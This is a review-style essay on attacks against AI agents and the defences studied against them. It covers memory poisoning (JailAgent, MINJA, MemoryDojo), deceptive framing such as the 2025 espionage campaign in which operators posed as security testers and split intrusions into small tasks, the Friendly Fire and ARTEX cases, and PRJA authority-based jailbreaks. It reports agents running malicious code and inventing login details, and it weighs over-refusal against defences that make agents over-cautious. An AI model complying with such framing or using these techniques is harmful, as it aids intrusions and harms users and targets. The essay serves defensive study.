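JailAgent's success rate ranged from 31% to 91% across all models. It usually beat the methods it was compared with, though the paper's text makes the margins look larger than they are. For example, the reported lead of 20.58% over AgentPoison on MMLU with GPT-5 is a relative difference, equal to 11 percentage points.

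### Altered reasoning or control over selection

The task scores hardly changed because Mao and colleagues define JailAgent's aim as making the agent depart from its normal decision process while still reaching the correct result. In their example, VideoAgent had to name the main tool used in a video, which was a rake. Under attack, it speculated about a mysterious tool that appeared in none of the frames, then chose the rake. The study counted the attack as a success on all three of its measures.

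Many other successes were probably of this kind. On MMLU, 66% of attacks succeeded and 72% of answers were correct. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 38% of runs were successful attacks with correct answers. (They may not, because the paper defines its task scores as performance without an attack, yet reports a separate score for each attack.) The success rate therefore measures how often the agent's reasoning looked disturbed, and the study does not count harmful actions.

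The attacker also needs extensive access. Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and write to the memory store but cannot access the agent's main model. Yet their method lets the attacker's ranking component choose the agent's output, which someone who can only plant a record could not do.

Controlling which candidate answer is selected can produce a high success rate even if the model's reasoning is unchanged, just as counting the best of several tries can. If 10% of a model's candidate answers contain odd reasoning, a component that selects such an answer whenever one is available will find one among eight candidates 57% of the time.

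In one of the study's experiments with GPT-4o, cutting the number of candidates by 80% lowered the success rate from 63% to 56% on StrategyQA, from 56% to 51% on MIMIC-III and from 45% to 38% on EgoSchema. A wide choice of candidates therefore explains only a small part of the result. But the ranking component still had candidates to choose from, and the researchers never removed it. To separate the two effects, they would have needed to test planted records without the ranking component, and the ranking component with a clean memory.

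The success rates closely follow the retrieval rates, which suggests that the planted records matter. But it is unknown how much the records alter the agent's reasoning without the ranking component.

### An attacker who can only talk to the agent

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed far less access. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attack, MINJA, leads the agent to write reasoning that substitutes one patient, medicine or product for another, and the agent saves this reasoning as a past case. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the case, follows its reasoning and looks up the second patient instead.

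The researchers tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, shopping and multiple-choice questions. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's requests and repeated it for 76.8% of later requests from victims. This is better evidence of redirected reasoning than JailAgent's results, because the attacker controlled neither the memory store nor the choice of output.

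The memories in these tests were nearly empty at the start, which helped the attacker. As the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 69% to 31%, though it stayed above 80% on two other datasets. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues found a steeper drop on GPT-4o mini in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). The success rate was 62% with an empty memory and 7% when the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the victim. They tested only one pair of patients, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

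### One planted text, many later tasks

An attacker who isn't a user can also reach an agent's memory through its tools. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the instruction as a preference might leak every later one too.

Researchers planted an instruction in the text of one tool result, then observed GPT-5.6 Luna on a series of later tasks with each of five memory systems. With a plain version of the text, the agent carried out the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the text for each system, the range was 9% to 46%.

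The attacks rarely failed because the text wasn't stored. Four of the systems saved some version of the plain text in at least 98% of runs, but they retrieved it in only 33% to 90% of later tasks. When they did retrieve it, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time. An agent that acted on the instruction often saved a record of doing so, which could make the instruction look like established practice. With the refined text, when one system, A-MEM, retrieved the instruction in a later task, the results included one of these newer records 63% of the time.

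As with MINJA, existing memories weakened the attack. When memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations, the agent carried out the instruction in at most 5% of later tasks, and on one system it never did. But on the most affected system, the agent still carried out the instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

### Harmful lessons from true cases

Attackers can also poison an agent's reflections, even with accurate material. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack that gives an agent unusual cases in which a method works. When the agent reviews them, it writes itself a general rule to use that method, but the rule fails on ordinary tasks. The agent then trusts its own rule more than it would trust one from someone else.

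A security system that learns from experience can make the same kind of mistake. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence observes a real attack and writes a policy that blocks it, but the policy also causes a lasting failure of normal service. The attacker causes this failure without ever touching the stored policies.

### Screening and ranking memories

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they act when the agent stores a record, retrieves it or uses it. A filter at the storage stage can look for hostile content, but a plain false statement contains little that it can detect. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this on Aegis, his own memory product, by adding false statements such as a wrong number of music playlists. These statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the accuracy of its answers from 85%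 to 30%. The filter caught none of the 360 false statements, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test.

Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they used GPT-4o to detect MINJA. A detection prompt written for the health-records agent caught 131 of 135 attack requests on one dataset, but none of the 135 against the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping-agent attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the hospital records.

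At retrieval, software can favour records from trusted sources. Aegis ranks each record by a weighted sum:

score = a × similarity + b × trust

With the product's default weights, a trusted record could outrank an untrusted one only if its similarity score was less than 0.175 lower. The false statements had gained 0.32 in similarity by closely resembling the expected questions, so the defence made no measurable difference. A larger weight on trust raised accuracy from 32% to 70% in a test where most untrusted records were harmless. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the larger weight excluded all of them, and accuracy fell to 4%.

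### Recording where memories came from

Ranking memories by source and restricting what they can do both require a reliable record of where each memory came from. An agent can lose that record when it summarises a web page, because the summary then looks like the agent's own note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) therefore proposes that trusted software, not the agent, should record each memory's true origin. *MemLineage* (2026) adds a cryptographic signature to each entry and tracks which entries the agent derived from others.

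*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how much such records help. Six models worked through 60 simulated sessions of office tasks, with 150 planted items per model. In one condition, the agent saw labels showing which memories came from outside documents. In another, software also enforced the labels, so a memory from an outside document could not trigger a payment or data transfer until the user confirmed it.

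| Model | Planted items saved (%) | Attack success, no defence (%) | Labels shown (%) | Labels enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43 | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models. The remaining 5% on Llama came from a simulated user who approved one in ten bad requests for confirmation. The rate rose to 15% with a user who approved half of them.

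With no attacker present, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user under enforcement, down from between 89% and 100%. Each genuine fact from outside required one exchange with the user, after which the software treated it as the user's own statement. With labels but no enforcement, the most cautious models completed only 70% to 75% of requests unaided. The memory system had merged the user's answers with untrusted notes and marked the result untrusted, so the agents asked again.

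Recording where each memory came from also made it possible to remove planted items later. When Motwani withdrew the documents that contained planted items, none of those items remained in the labelled memories. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the planted items the agents had saved remained, because the agents' notes did not name their sources. The test did not measure how many genuine memories were also removed.

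These results come from tests with simple planted texts that were not designed to evade the defence, and with a simulated user who always knew the right answer. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot write to the memory store, but JailAgent's attacker can. Labels that mark all users as equally trusted would not stop MINJA either, because its attacker is a user.

Enforcement and the success rates covered only requests that had an outside effect. When the agents had only untrusted memories to draw on for a draft, such as a payment sheet, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them in 74 of 156 cases and GPT-6.1 Terra in 107 of 114, even with the labels visible. A false account number could therefore still end up in a document that the user later relies on.

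## Harmful tasks presented as legitimate work

A poisoned memory gives an agent a false fact, such as the wrong account number for a supplier. In semantic framing, an attacker lies about who is asking for a task, why they want it done, or what larger job it belongs to. The agent may then reason soundly from a false premise. For example, an agent that believes a company has hired it to test the company's defences can correctly conclude that it should look for weaknesses. If the company never agreed to a test, the same reasoning leads the agent to break into the company's systems.

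Forged reasoning works mainly through its style, whereas semantic framing needs a story that is plausible to the agent. The user may supply this story, as in a jailbreak, or a third party may plant it in something the agent reads.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

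Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators lied about the purpose of the work. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said that Claude was helping with defensive testing. According to a shorter summary by Anthropic, they also told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. The story was believable because security firms do penetration testing, in which they break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. An honest tester has the owner's permission, but a spy may take the same technical steps, so the steps alone do not show whether the work is legitimate.

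The operators also built software that split each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and the instances did not see the malicious plan that connected them. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, models could in principle combine the clues to a harmful purpose because one text contained them all, but an instance that receives only one clue can't, however long it reasons.

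Task splitting probably doesn't fully explain why Claude complied. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept track of its work across sessions lasting several days and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value, which is hardly part of an ordinary defensive test. Perhaps the story about testing seemed to justify even this, or perhaps Claude stopped questioning the purpose of the work once it had accepted the story. Anthropic gives no refusal rates and did not test the false story and the task splitting separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

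Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on a stage that needed two to ten minutes of human work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. It also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results.

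These percentages cover running the attacks, not preparing them. Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people built the software, which was the hardest part. He estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI, but he did not consider it fully automatic.

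Anthropic eventually detected the group because its activity was sustained. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying the affected organisations. It has published little about how it detected the group, but a company that sees many requests together can recognise a pattern that isn't visible in the requests to any single instance of its model.

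### What critics disputed

Most of the criticism concerned how much the AI had contributed and how little outsiders could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces to help others recognise the intruders. He also said that their techniques were standard and that existing products already detect them. Klein replied that the company had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had to step in.

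Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group seeking secrecy could have used a private model, so this one may have wanted to be noticed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, found that many people in the security industry thought the AI's role was unclear.

Few of these objections bear on whether the false story worked. The closest came from Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. But the operators reportedly lied about who they were and asked for work that security professionals ask for every day, which required no special power over the model.

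### "Friendly Fire": a security review that ran malware

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, showed that a third party could similarly mislead an agent whose user was honest. They tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a common job, checking somebody else's code for security problems. Both agents ran in optional modes in which an automatic classifier, instead of the user, approves commands that seem safe.

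The researchers took a copy of geopy, a public software library for looking up map coordinates, and added a malicious program. They also added files that described the program as one of the project's routine security checks and gave misleading evidence that it was harmless. When the user asked for a security test, which can reasonably include running a project's own security checks, the agents examined the program, judged it safe and relevant, and ran it on the user's machine.

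Milanov and Khlaaf designed the deception for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They repeated the attack many times but published no success rate, so the study shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. The Hacker News (2026) found no reports of anyone using it outside the laboratory. The researchers ended the demonstration as soon as the program ran and did not try to take further control of the machine.

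Claude Code had earlier stopped a much cruder attack, in which a software maintainer hid an order to delete tests and code. Friendly Fire contained no such obvious order. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the code contained any prompt injections, both answered no.

In some runs, the newer models noticed signs of trouble. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy project, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised that the program did not match its supposed source code. Neither model concluded that the program was malicious, and both ran it. A careful human reviewer would stop at such a mismatch, at least until someone had explained it.

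The AI Now Institute concludes that better models cannot fix the problem, because models are inherently unable to distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. The attack worked on four models from two companies, which shows that the weakness is widespread but can't show that it is permanent. OpenAI greatly improved resistance to a different kind of attack, forged reasoning, by training against it. The diagnosis may also be incomplete, because an agent that treated a document only as information could still believe its false description of a program and decide for itself that running the program would help.

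### ARTEX: a suspicion that did not last

In November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX, an autonomous penetration-testing agent, against organisations around the world since at least August. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal records of about 67,000 people from financial companies. Later that month, the Danish security firm Baldur turned the tool against the person operating it.

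In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026), Baldur's principal consultant, describes running ARTEX on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and setting it to attack Baldur's own website. He had planted what looked like a careless leak of secret login details on the site, and the leak led to a hostile script. ARTEX inspected what it had found, raised the possibility that it was a trap, and correctly refused to run the script. It had also found Baldur's published research and used it in its assessment.

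However, the agent kept pursuing the supposed secret. Baldur's server returned misleading responses that made running the script look like a normal part of fixing a technical fault, and ARTEX eventually ran it. This gave Joensen control inside ARTEX's container, a partly isolated environment that also held the tool's control panel and the operator's keys.

ARTEX was right to be suspicious of the script and at first refused. The later responses came from the same server that had aroused its suspicion, and they did not show that the script was safe. They did, however, shift the agent's attention from whether the script was dangerous to why it wasn't working. *SEAM* similarly found that agents often confirmed actions that they could recognise as harmful when asked to judge them. Nothing made ARTEX's first refusal binding on later steps, and an attacker who controls the server can keep responding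 until the agent relents.

Joensen documented one successful run with one model, which is weak evidence of how often this would happen. He also didn't break out of the container into the underlying machine. In a separate test, he misled ARTEX about which systems belonged to the target, and it began building tools to scan itself.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) describes a larger test that appeared at the same time, in which NebuSec, an American security company, built decoy web services for ARTEX to attack. In 33 of 36 runs on the first six decoys, the agent ran NebuSec's code while doing an ordinary-looking task, such as loading a backup. The fastest success took 27 seconds. A seventh decoy, added later, worked in all eight runs. The decoys also contained eight direct instructions to the agent, and it obeyed none of them.

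The contrast suggests that ARTEX resisted direct instructions much better than it resisted ordinary-looking tasks that misled it about what it was doing. But the comparison wasn't controlled. NebuSec chose the scenarios itself and gave its two models different tasks, and the direct instructions may have differed from the ordinary-looking tasks in other ways.

In the ARTEX cases, unlike the usual case, a criminal was using the deceived agent, and those who deceived it were defending themselves. Training models to be harder to deceive would protect an honest user's email assistant and criminals who run an agent like ARTEX equally.

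### Testing authority and excuses separately

None of these cases shows which part of a false story persuades a model. In *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Wang and Wang (2026) tested two common parts of such stories separately, although their experiments involved no agents or actions. Their method, PRJA, tries to make a model include harmful content in its reasoning about an ordinary question without changing its answer.

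PRJA first uses an assistant model to select harmful themes that fit the question, then adds two kinds of framing from social psychology. The first, based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, presents the request as coming from a suitable authority. The second, based on Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, gives the model the kind of excuse people make for their own conduct, such as that it serves a worthy purpose or that somebody else is responsible.

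Wang and Wang tested PRJA on 100 questions from each of five collections, which included medical and legal questions. Its average success rate was 87% on DeepSeek R1, 86% on Qwen2.5-Max and 78% on o4-mini, or 83.6% overall. Two earlier attacks averaged about 20% and 11%, but the comparison favours PRJA because their designers wanted harmful answers and had no reason to keep the answer unchanged.

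The scoring was also lenient. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of the reasoning from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as harmful. The researchers made three attempts at each question and kept the most harmful success. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an overall success rate of 83.6% would mean about 45% per attempt.

The more useful results come from removing parts of the framing. The averages below cover three of the five collections.

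| Attack success rate (%) | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79 | 86 |
| Without the appeal to authority | 54 | 71 |
| Without the moral excuse | 65 | 69 |
| Without either | 40 | 65 |

On o4-mini, removing both kinds of framing halved the success rate, and the appeal to authority mattered more than the excuse. On Qwen2.5-Max, most attacks worked without any psychological framing, so much of their success must have come from the harmful themes. Wang and Wang did not replace the removed text with neutral text of the same length, so some of the difference may have come from the prompt being shorter or less detailed.

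They suggest that o4-mini is sensitive to authority because OpenAI trained it to follow an instruction hierarchy. But that hierarchy ranks instructions by the role of whoever gives them, and a user who claims to represent an official body is still a user. If their explanation is right, o4-mini had learned to respect authority without learning to check whether a claim to it was true.

PRJA provides little evidence about harmful actions. The models had no tools to misuse, and the study counted an attack as a failure if it changed the answer, so the results could not show that framing changes a model's decision. o4-mini's full reasoning is hidden, so the researchers were presumably judging an explanation written for the reader, which may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer.

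### Why a model cannot check most claims from text alone

A model that receives a request for a penetration test has to judge whether the person asking has permission. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the wording can tell it:

odds of an attacker after reading = odds before reading × P(text | attacker) / P(text | honest user)

Suppose one in 50 requests presented as security testing comes from an attacker. If attackers and honest testers are equally likely to write a given message, the odds that it came from an attacker are still 1 to 49 after the agent reads it. More reasoning about the same words can't improve on that. Reasoning can help when an attacker makes a mistake, such as claiming to test a bank's defences while asking for its customers' data to be sorted for sale, but a competent attacker copies what honest people write.

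The model therefore needs evidence that the attacker doesn't control. In the ARTEX test, the agent went back to Baldur's server for an explanation, and in Friendly Fire, the agents examined files that the attacker had prepared for inspection, so neither check was independent. Comparing the suspect files with the original geopy project was a better test because the attacker had not altered the original, and it produced a useful warning. Even that comparison might fail in a real attack on the original project.

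Some claims are easier to check than others. An agent with the right tools can often establish where a file came from. To verify permission to test a system, it needs confirmation from the system's owner through a channel that the person asking can't forge. An employer's name is weaker evidence, since an employee of a real security firm may still attack a system without permission. Nobody, including a human expert, can directly verify what a person intends to do with the results. But a human tester has usually met the client and signed a contract before starting work, while a model may have only a paragraph of text.

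Splitting a harmful job into small tasks makes verification harder still, because an agent might not know the larger job exists even if it could confirm every statement in its own task. The evidence of harm is spread over many conversations, and only someone with access to all of them, such as the model's provider, can put it together.

### The cost of suspicion

A model could protect itself by refusing every request that an attacker might plausibly make, but it would then also refuse security professionals, who need to find weaknesses, write programs that exploit them and examine malware. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Tentler complaining that models supposedly gave the attackers what they wanted while stonewalling everybody else. His complaint is anecdotal and does not show how often models refuse honest security work.

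Even a fairly accurate filter could turn away far more honest people than attackers, because honest people far outnumber them. Suppose 100,000 people ask for help with security work and 100 of them are attackers. A filter that refuses 90% of the attackers and 5% of the honest users would stop 90 attackers and turn away 4,995 honest users, or about 55 for every attacker stopped. Attackers could also reword their requests or split them into smaller ones, so the filter might most easily refuse honest professionals who describe their work frankly.

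Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers. Anthropic argues that the abilities misused in the 2025 campaign are also crucial for protecting systems, and its own investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the models, but the AI Now Institute, which advises against giving untrusted material to agents that can run code, also acknowledges that tighter restrictions on agents remove useful functions. For example, a reviewer who cannot run unfamiliar programs will avoid traps like Friendly Fire but miss faults that appear only when a program runs.

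Watching for patterns across many requests, as Anthropic did in 2025, lets a provider refuse fewer individual tasks. But the provider must also monitor honest customers' work, and it may recognise the pattern only after some harm has occurred. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had already broken into several of its targets.

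## What defences have been shown to do

Defences for agents take two approaches. Some are meant to improve the model's reasoning, so that it recognises hostile text and keeps to the user's task. Rewriting an agent's history after each review is one example. Others are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes reason badly, and they limit the actions that can result. These include caps on the agent's steps and rules about what a stored memory may trigger.

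Either approach can make an agent less useful. An email assistant that never opened an email would be immune to hostile ones, but it couldn't do its job. A fair test therefore also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Training on explanations of past failures

Developers often train a model to resist planted instructions by showing it tasks that contain them, together with the correct next action. The model learns what to do, but not why the alternatives were wrong. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) added explanations based on the model's own mistakes.

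They started with records of agents completing ordinary tasks correctly and inserted planted instructions into some of the tool results. At each step, the model in training proposed three possible actions, some of which obeyed the attacker. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then wrote a short reflection, having been told the correct action and the location of the attack. The reflection stated the user's goal, identified the planted instruction, and explained what harm the bad proposals would have caused. Finally, the researchers trained the smaller model to write such a reflection itself and then act correctly. If H is the context so far, C the reflection and a the correct action, the training minimises

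L = −log P(C | H) − log P(a | H, C)

so the model has to learn both to write the explanation and to act on it. In use, nobody tells the model where the attack is.

On AgentDojo's simulated tasks, the training cut the success rate of attacks that used the benchmark's standard planted message from 7.6% to 1.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 17.0% to 1.1% on Qwen3-8B. After training, Llama completed 37% of ordinary tasks, up from 28%, perhaps because it also learned to use tools from the training records. Qwen3-8B's completion rate fell from 61% to 52%.

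Wang and colleagues then used RL-Hammer, which trains an attacking model by trial and error against one particular agent. On 100 cases from InjecAgent, the attacking model's final success rate was 98.5% against the original Llama model and 17.5% against the trained one. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 59.5% and 17.0%.

A further experiment tested which part of the reflection mattered. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on reflections that still stated the goal and identified the planted instruction, but left out the discussion of the bad proposals. RL-Hammer succeeded against this copy 65% of the time, so the copy was no safer than the untrained model. Learning to point out an attack evidently wasn't enough to prevent it, which fits the earlier cases in which agents noticed signs of an attack and went along with it anyway.

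The protection also depends on the model writing out its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the trained Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1.1% to 14.3%. An attacker who could forge or cut short the reasoning might remove much of the benefit, but these experiments tested only planted instructions.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker agent

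This kind of training needs a supply of attacks, and developers increasingly generate them automatically, as OpenAI did with its attacking model GPT-Red. They collect every planted text that works and train the agent to resist the collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) showed that a larger collection can produce a weaker agent.

The researchers compared two attack generators on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attack texts, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. PISmith also produced slightly more working texts against Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then trained a separate copy of each model on each generator's texts. They did this in two ways, by having the copy imitate correct actions and by rewarding it for completing the user's task without the attacker's. Finally, they attacked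 every copy on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three methods that the copies had not seen in training. The table gives the success rate of whichever method worked best.

| Attack success rate (%) | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained by reward | 27.5 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reward | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by imitation | 15.0 | 20.0 |
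| Qwen3-4B, trained by imitation | 15.0 | 12.5 |

Training on the larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so three of the gaps amount to one or two tasks and could be due to chance. The remaining gap is eight tasks (19 against 11). *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates apply to known weak spots. Both agents in each comparison had been trained against attacks, so the results do not show that such training is worse than no training.

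He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An attacking model earns a reward for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it. Both generators include measures meant to force variety, but these compare wording, so an attacking model can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist few other attacks.

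To test this, the researchers used a language model to describe how each working attack had redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a set of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well these strategies explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, the score for the attack generator RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.2, and the score for another, PISmith, stagnated or fell. A third generator, which earned an extra reward for strategies not yet in its collection, reached about 0.6.

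Agents trained on this third collection had the lowest attack success rates in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. The third collection was also the largest, so size alone does no harm. Variety more likely explains the results, although the researchers also sampled the collections differently.

Training against attacks can also make an agent too cautious. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. He and colleagues reduced this problem by training the agent to make two checks before each action: whether the latest tool result tries to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves a goal the user set. They also scored each token y that the agent wrote:

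r(y) = log [P(y | told to ignore the attack) / P(y | told to obey it)]

A positive score means that the token fits an agent ignoring the attack. These token scores show which words led to a failure, whereas a single score for the whole task can't distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that stopped too early. With the full method, Llama completed 41% of ordinary tasks and Qwen3-4B 65%, both slightly more than before training.

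Filters can have a similar drawback. PromptGuard, a classifier that discards any tool result it flags, reduced the success rate of one type of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%. But the agent completed only 16% of its users' tasks, because the discarded results also contained information it needed. Under the same attack, the agent trained with PIPETTE completed 58% of tasks, and the attack succeeded 1.4% of the time.

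### Planning in isolation from untrusted tool descriptions

Agents choose tools by reading a short description of each one. These descriptions usually stay in the context at every step, and strangers may have written some of them. An audit cited by Qu and colleagues found at least one security flaw in 26% of 42,447 add-on skills for agents.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which one tool's description steers the agent towards another tool. For example, a weather tool's description might persuade an agent to make a payment, even though the agent never uses the weather tool. Removing the payment tool would stop the attack but also prevent legitimate payments.

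The Tool-Guard defence checks each proposed tool call before it runs. One check tests whether the call fits the user's request and the progress so far. The other tests whether the call's details, such as an account number, come from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check receives the tool descriptions, so a poisoned description cannot directly influence them. If a call fails a check, Tool-Guard moves the tool to a separate list and has the agent plan again, once with each list. For example, if a weather tool's poisoned description leads to a payment call that fails, the payment tool remains available, but the agent considers it without seeing the weather tool's description.

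In a test on the AgentDojo benchmark where about 40% of the tools had poisoned descriptions, the defence Tool-Guard cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 10.3% to zero. Over repeated runs with Tool-Guard, the rate averaged 0.8% on GPT-4o mini and 1.5% on GPT-4o. Automated attackers given details of how the defence worked repeatedly rewrote the descriptions, but succeeded on at most two of 97 tasks (2.1%), compared with 15 without the defence. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

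Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long. The average banking task went from 4 seconds to 15.

Tool-Guard's isolated planning mainly keeps the agent useful, while its checks account for most of the blocking. When Shi and colleagues removed the isolated planning on GPT-4o and kept only the checks, attack success stayed at 2.1%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 72% to 56%. The checks are themselves judgements by a language model, so Tool-Guard still relies on good reasoning, which it protects by limiting what the model sees.

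### An email that may inform a summary but not a payment

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces PACT, which tracks where each piece of information came from (provenance tracking) rather than judging whether a text is hostile. Before a tool runs, PACT checks each of the call's arguments, the details that the agent fills in, such as a recipient or a message body.

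Every argument has a role. A payment's recipient is a target, because it determines where the money goes, while the body of an email is content. Other roles cover commands, passwords, the selection of objects and settings that change a tool's behaviour. Every value also has a level of trust. Values fixed by the developer rank highest, followed by the user's words, ordinary tool results, and outside material such as web pages and emails. If the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels:

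τ(combined) = min(τ₁, τ₂)

PACT allows the call only if every argument meets the level its role requires, and it can also bar particular sources from a role.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message, send the summary to a manager, and pay the supplier using an account number the user provides. The message contains a different account number.

| Argument | Where the value came from | Role | Decision |
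|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of the summary | The user | Target | Allow |
| Text of the summary | The supplier's email | Content | Allow |
| Recipient of the payment | The user | Target | Allow |
| Recipient of the payment | The supplier's email | Target | Block |

PACT would block the payment even if the agent were convinced that the new account number was correct. A defence that approved or rejected whole tool calls would have trouble with the summary. If it blocked every call that used outside text, the manager would receive nothing. If it allowed them all, the supplier's email could also determine who received the summary.

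Copying the account number into a note first would not help the attacker, because the number keeps its low trust level. When Fan and colleagues stopped tracking trust levels between steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%. Removing the roles instead reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 40%.

A user may want to pay the account named in an invoice. PACT would block this payment too, unless the designers provide a trusted procedure that can approve the account number, such as a check against a list of known suppliers. The approval then covers only the roles the designers specified.

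### What PACT blocked and what it cost

Fan and colleagues tested PACT on AgentDojo with 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attack tasks. They compared it with CaMeL, in which one model plans from the user's request alone and a second model without tools reads the untrusted text.

| Model | Attack success, no defence (%) | Ordinary tasks, no defence (%) | Ordinary tasks, PACT (%) | Ordinary tasks, CaMeL (%) |
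|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 7.4 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 11.3 |
| Qwen-plus | 11.1 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-max | 3.7 | 46.4 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.7 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1 | 59.8 | 46.4 | 30.9 |

The paper's table shows no successful attacks under either defence, though its text implies that one attack succeeded against PACT on both Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. Only one to three of the 27 attacks had succeeded against the undefended agents, so this test could show little improvement in security. A test on InjecAgent is more convincing, because PACT and CaMeL each blocked all 1,598 harmful tool calls. The clearest result on AgentDojo is that PACT completed up to 15 percentage points fewer of the ordinary tasks than an undefended agent, though 7 to 16 points more than CaMeL.

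How much a defence reduces an agent's performance on ordinary tasks also depends on the model and the set-up. He and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks too, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's completion rate only from 62% to 58%.

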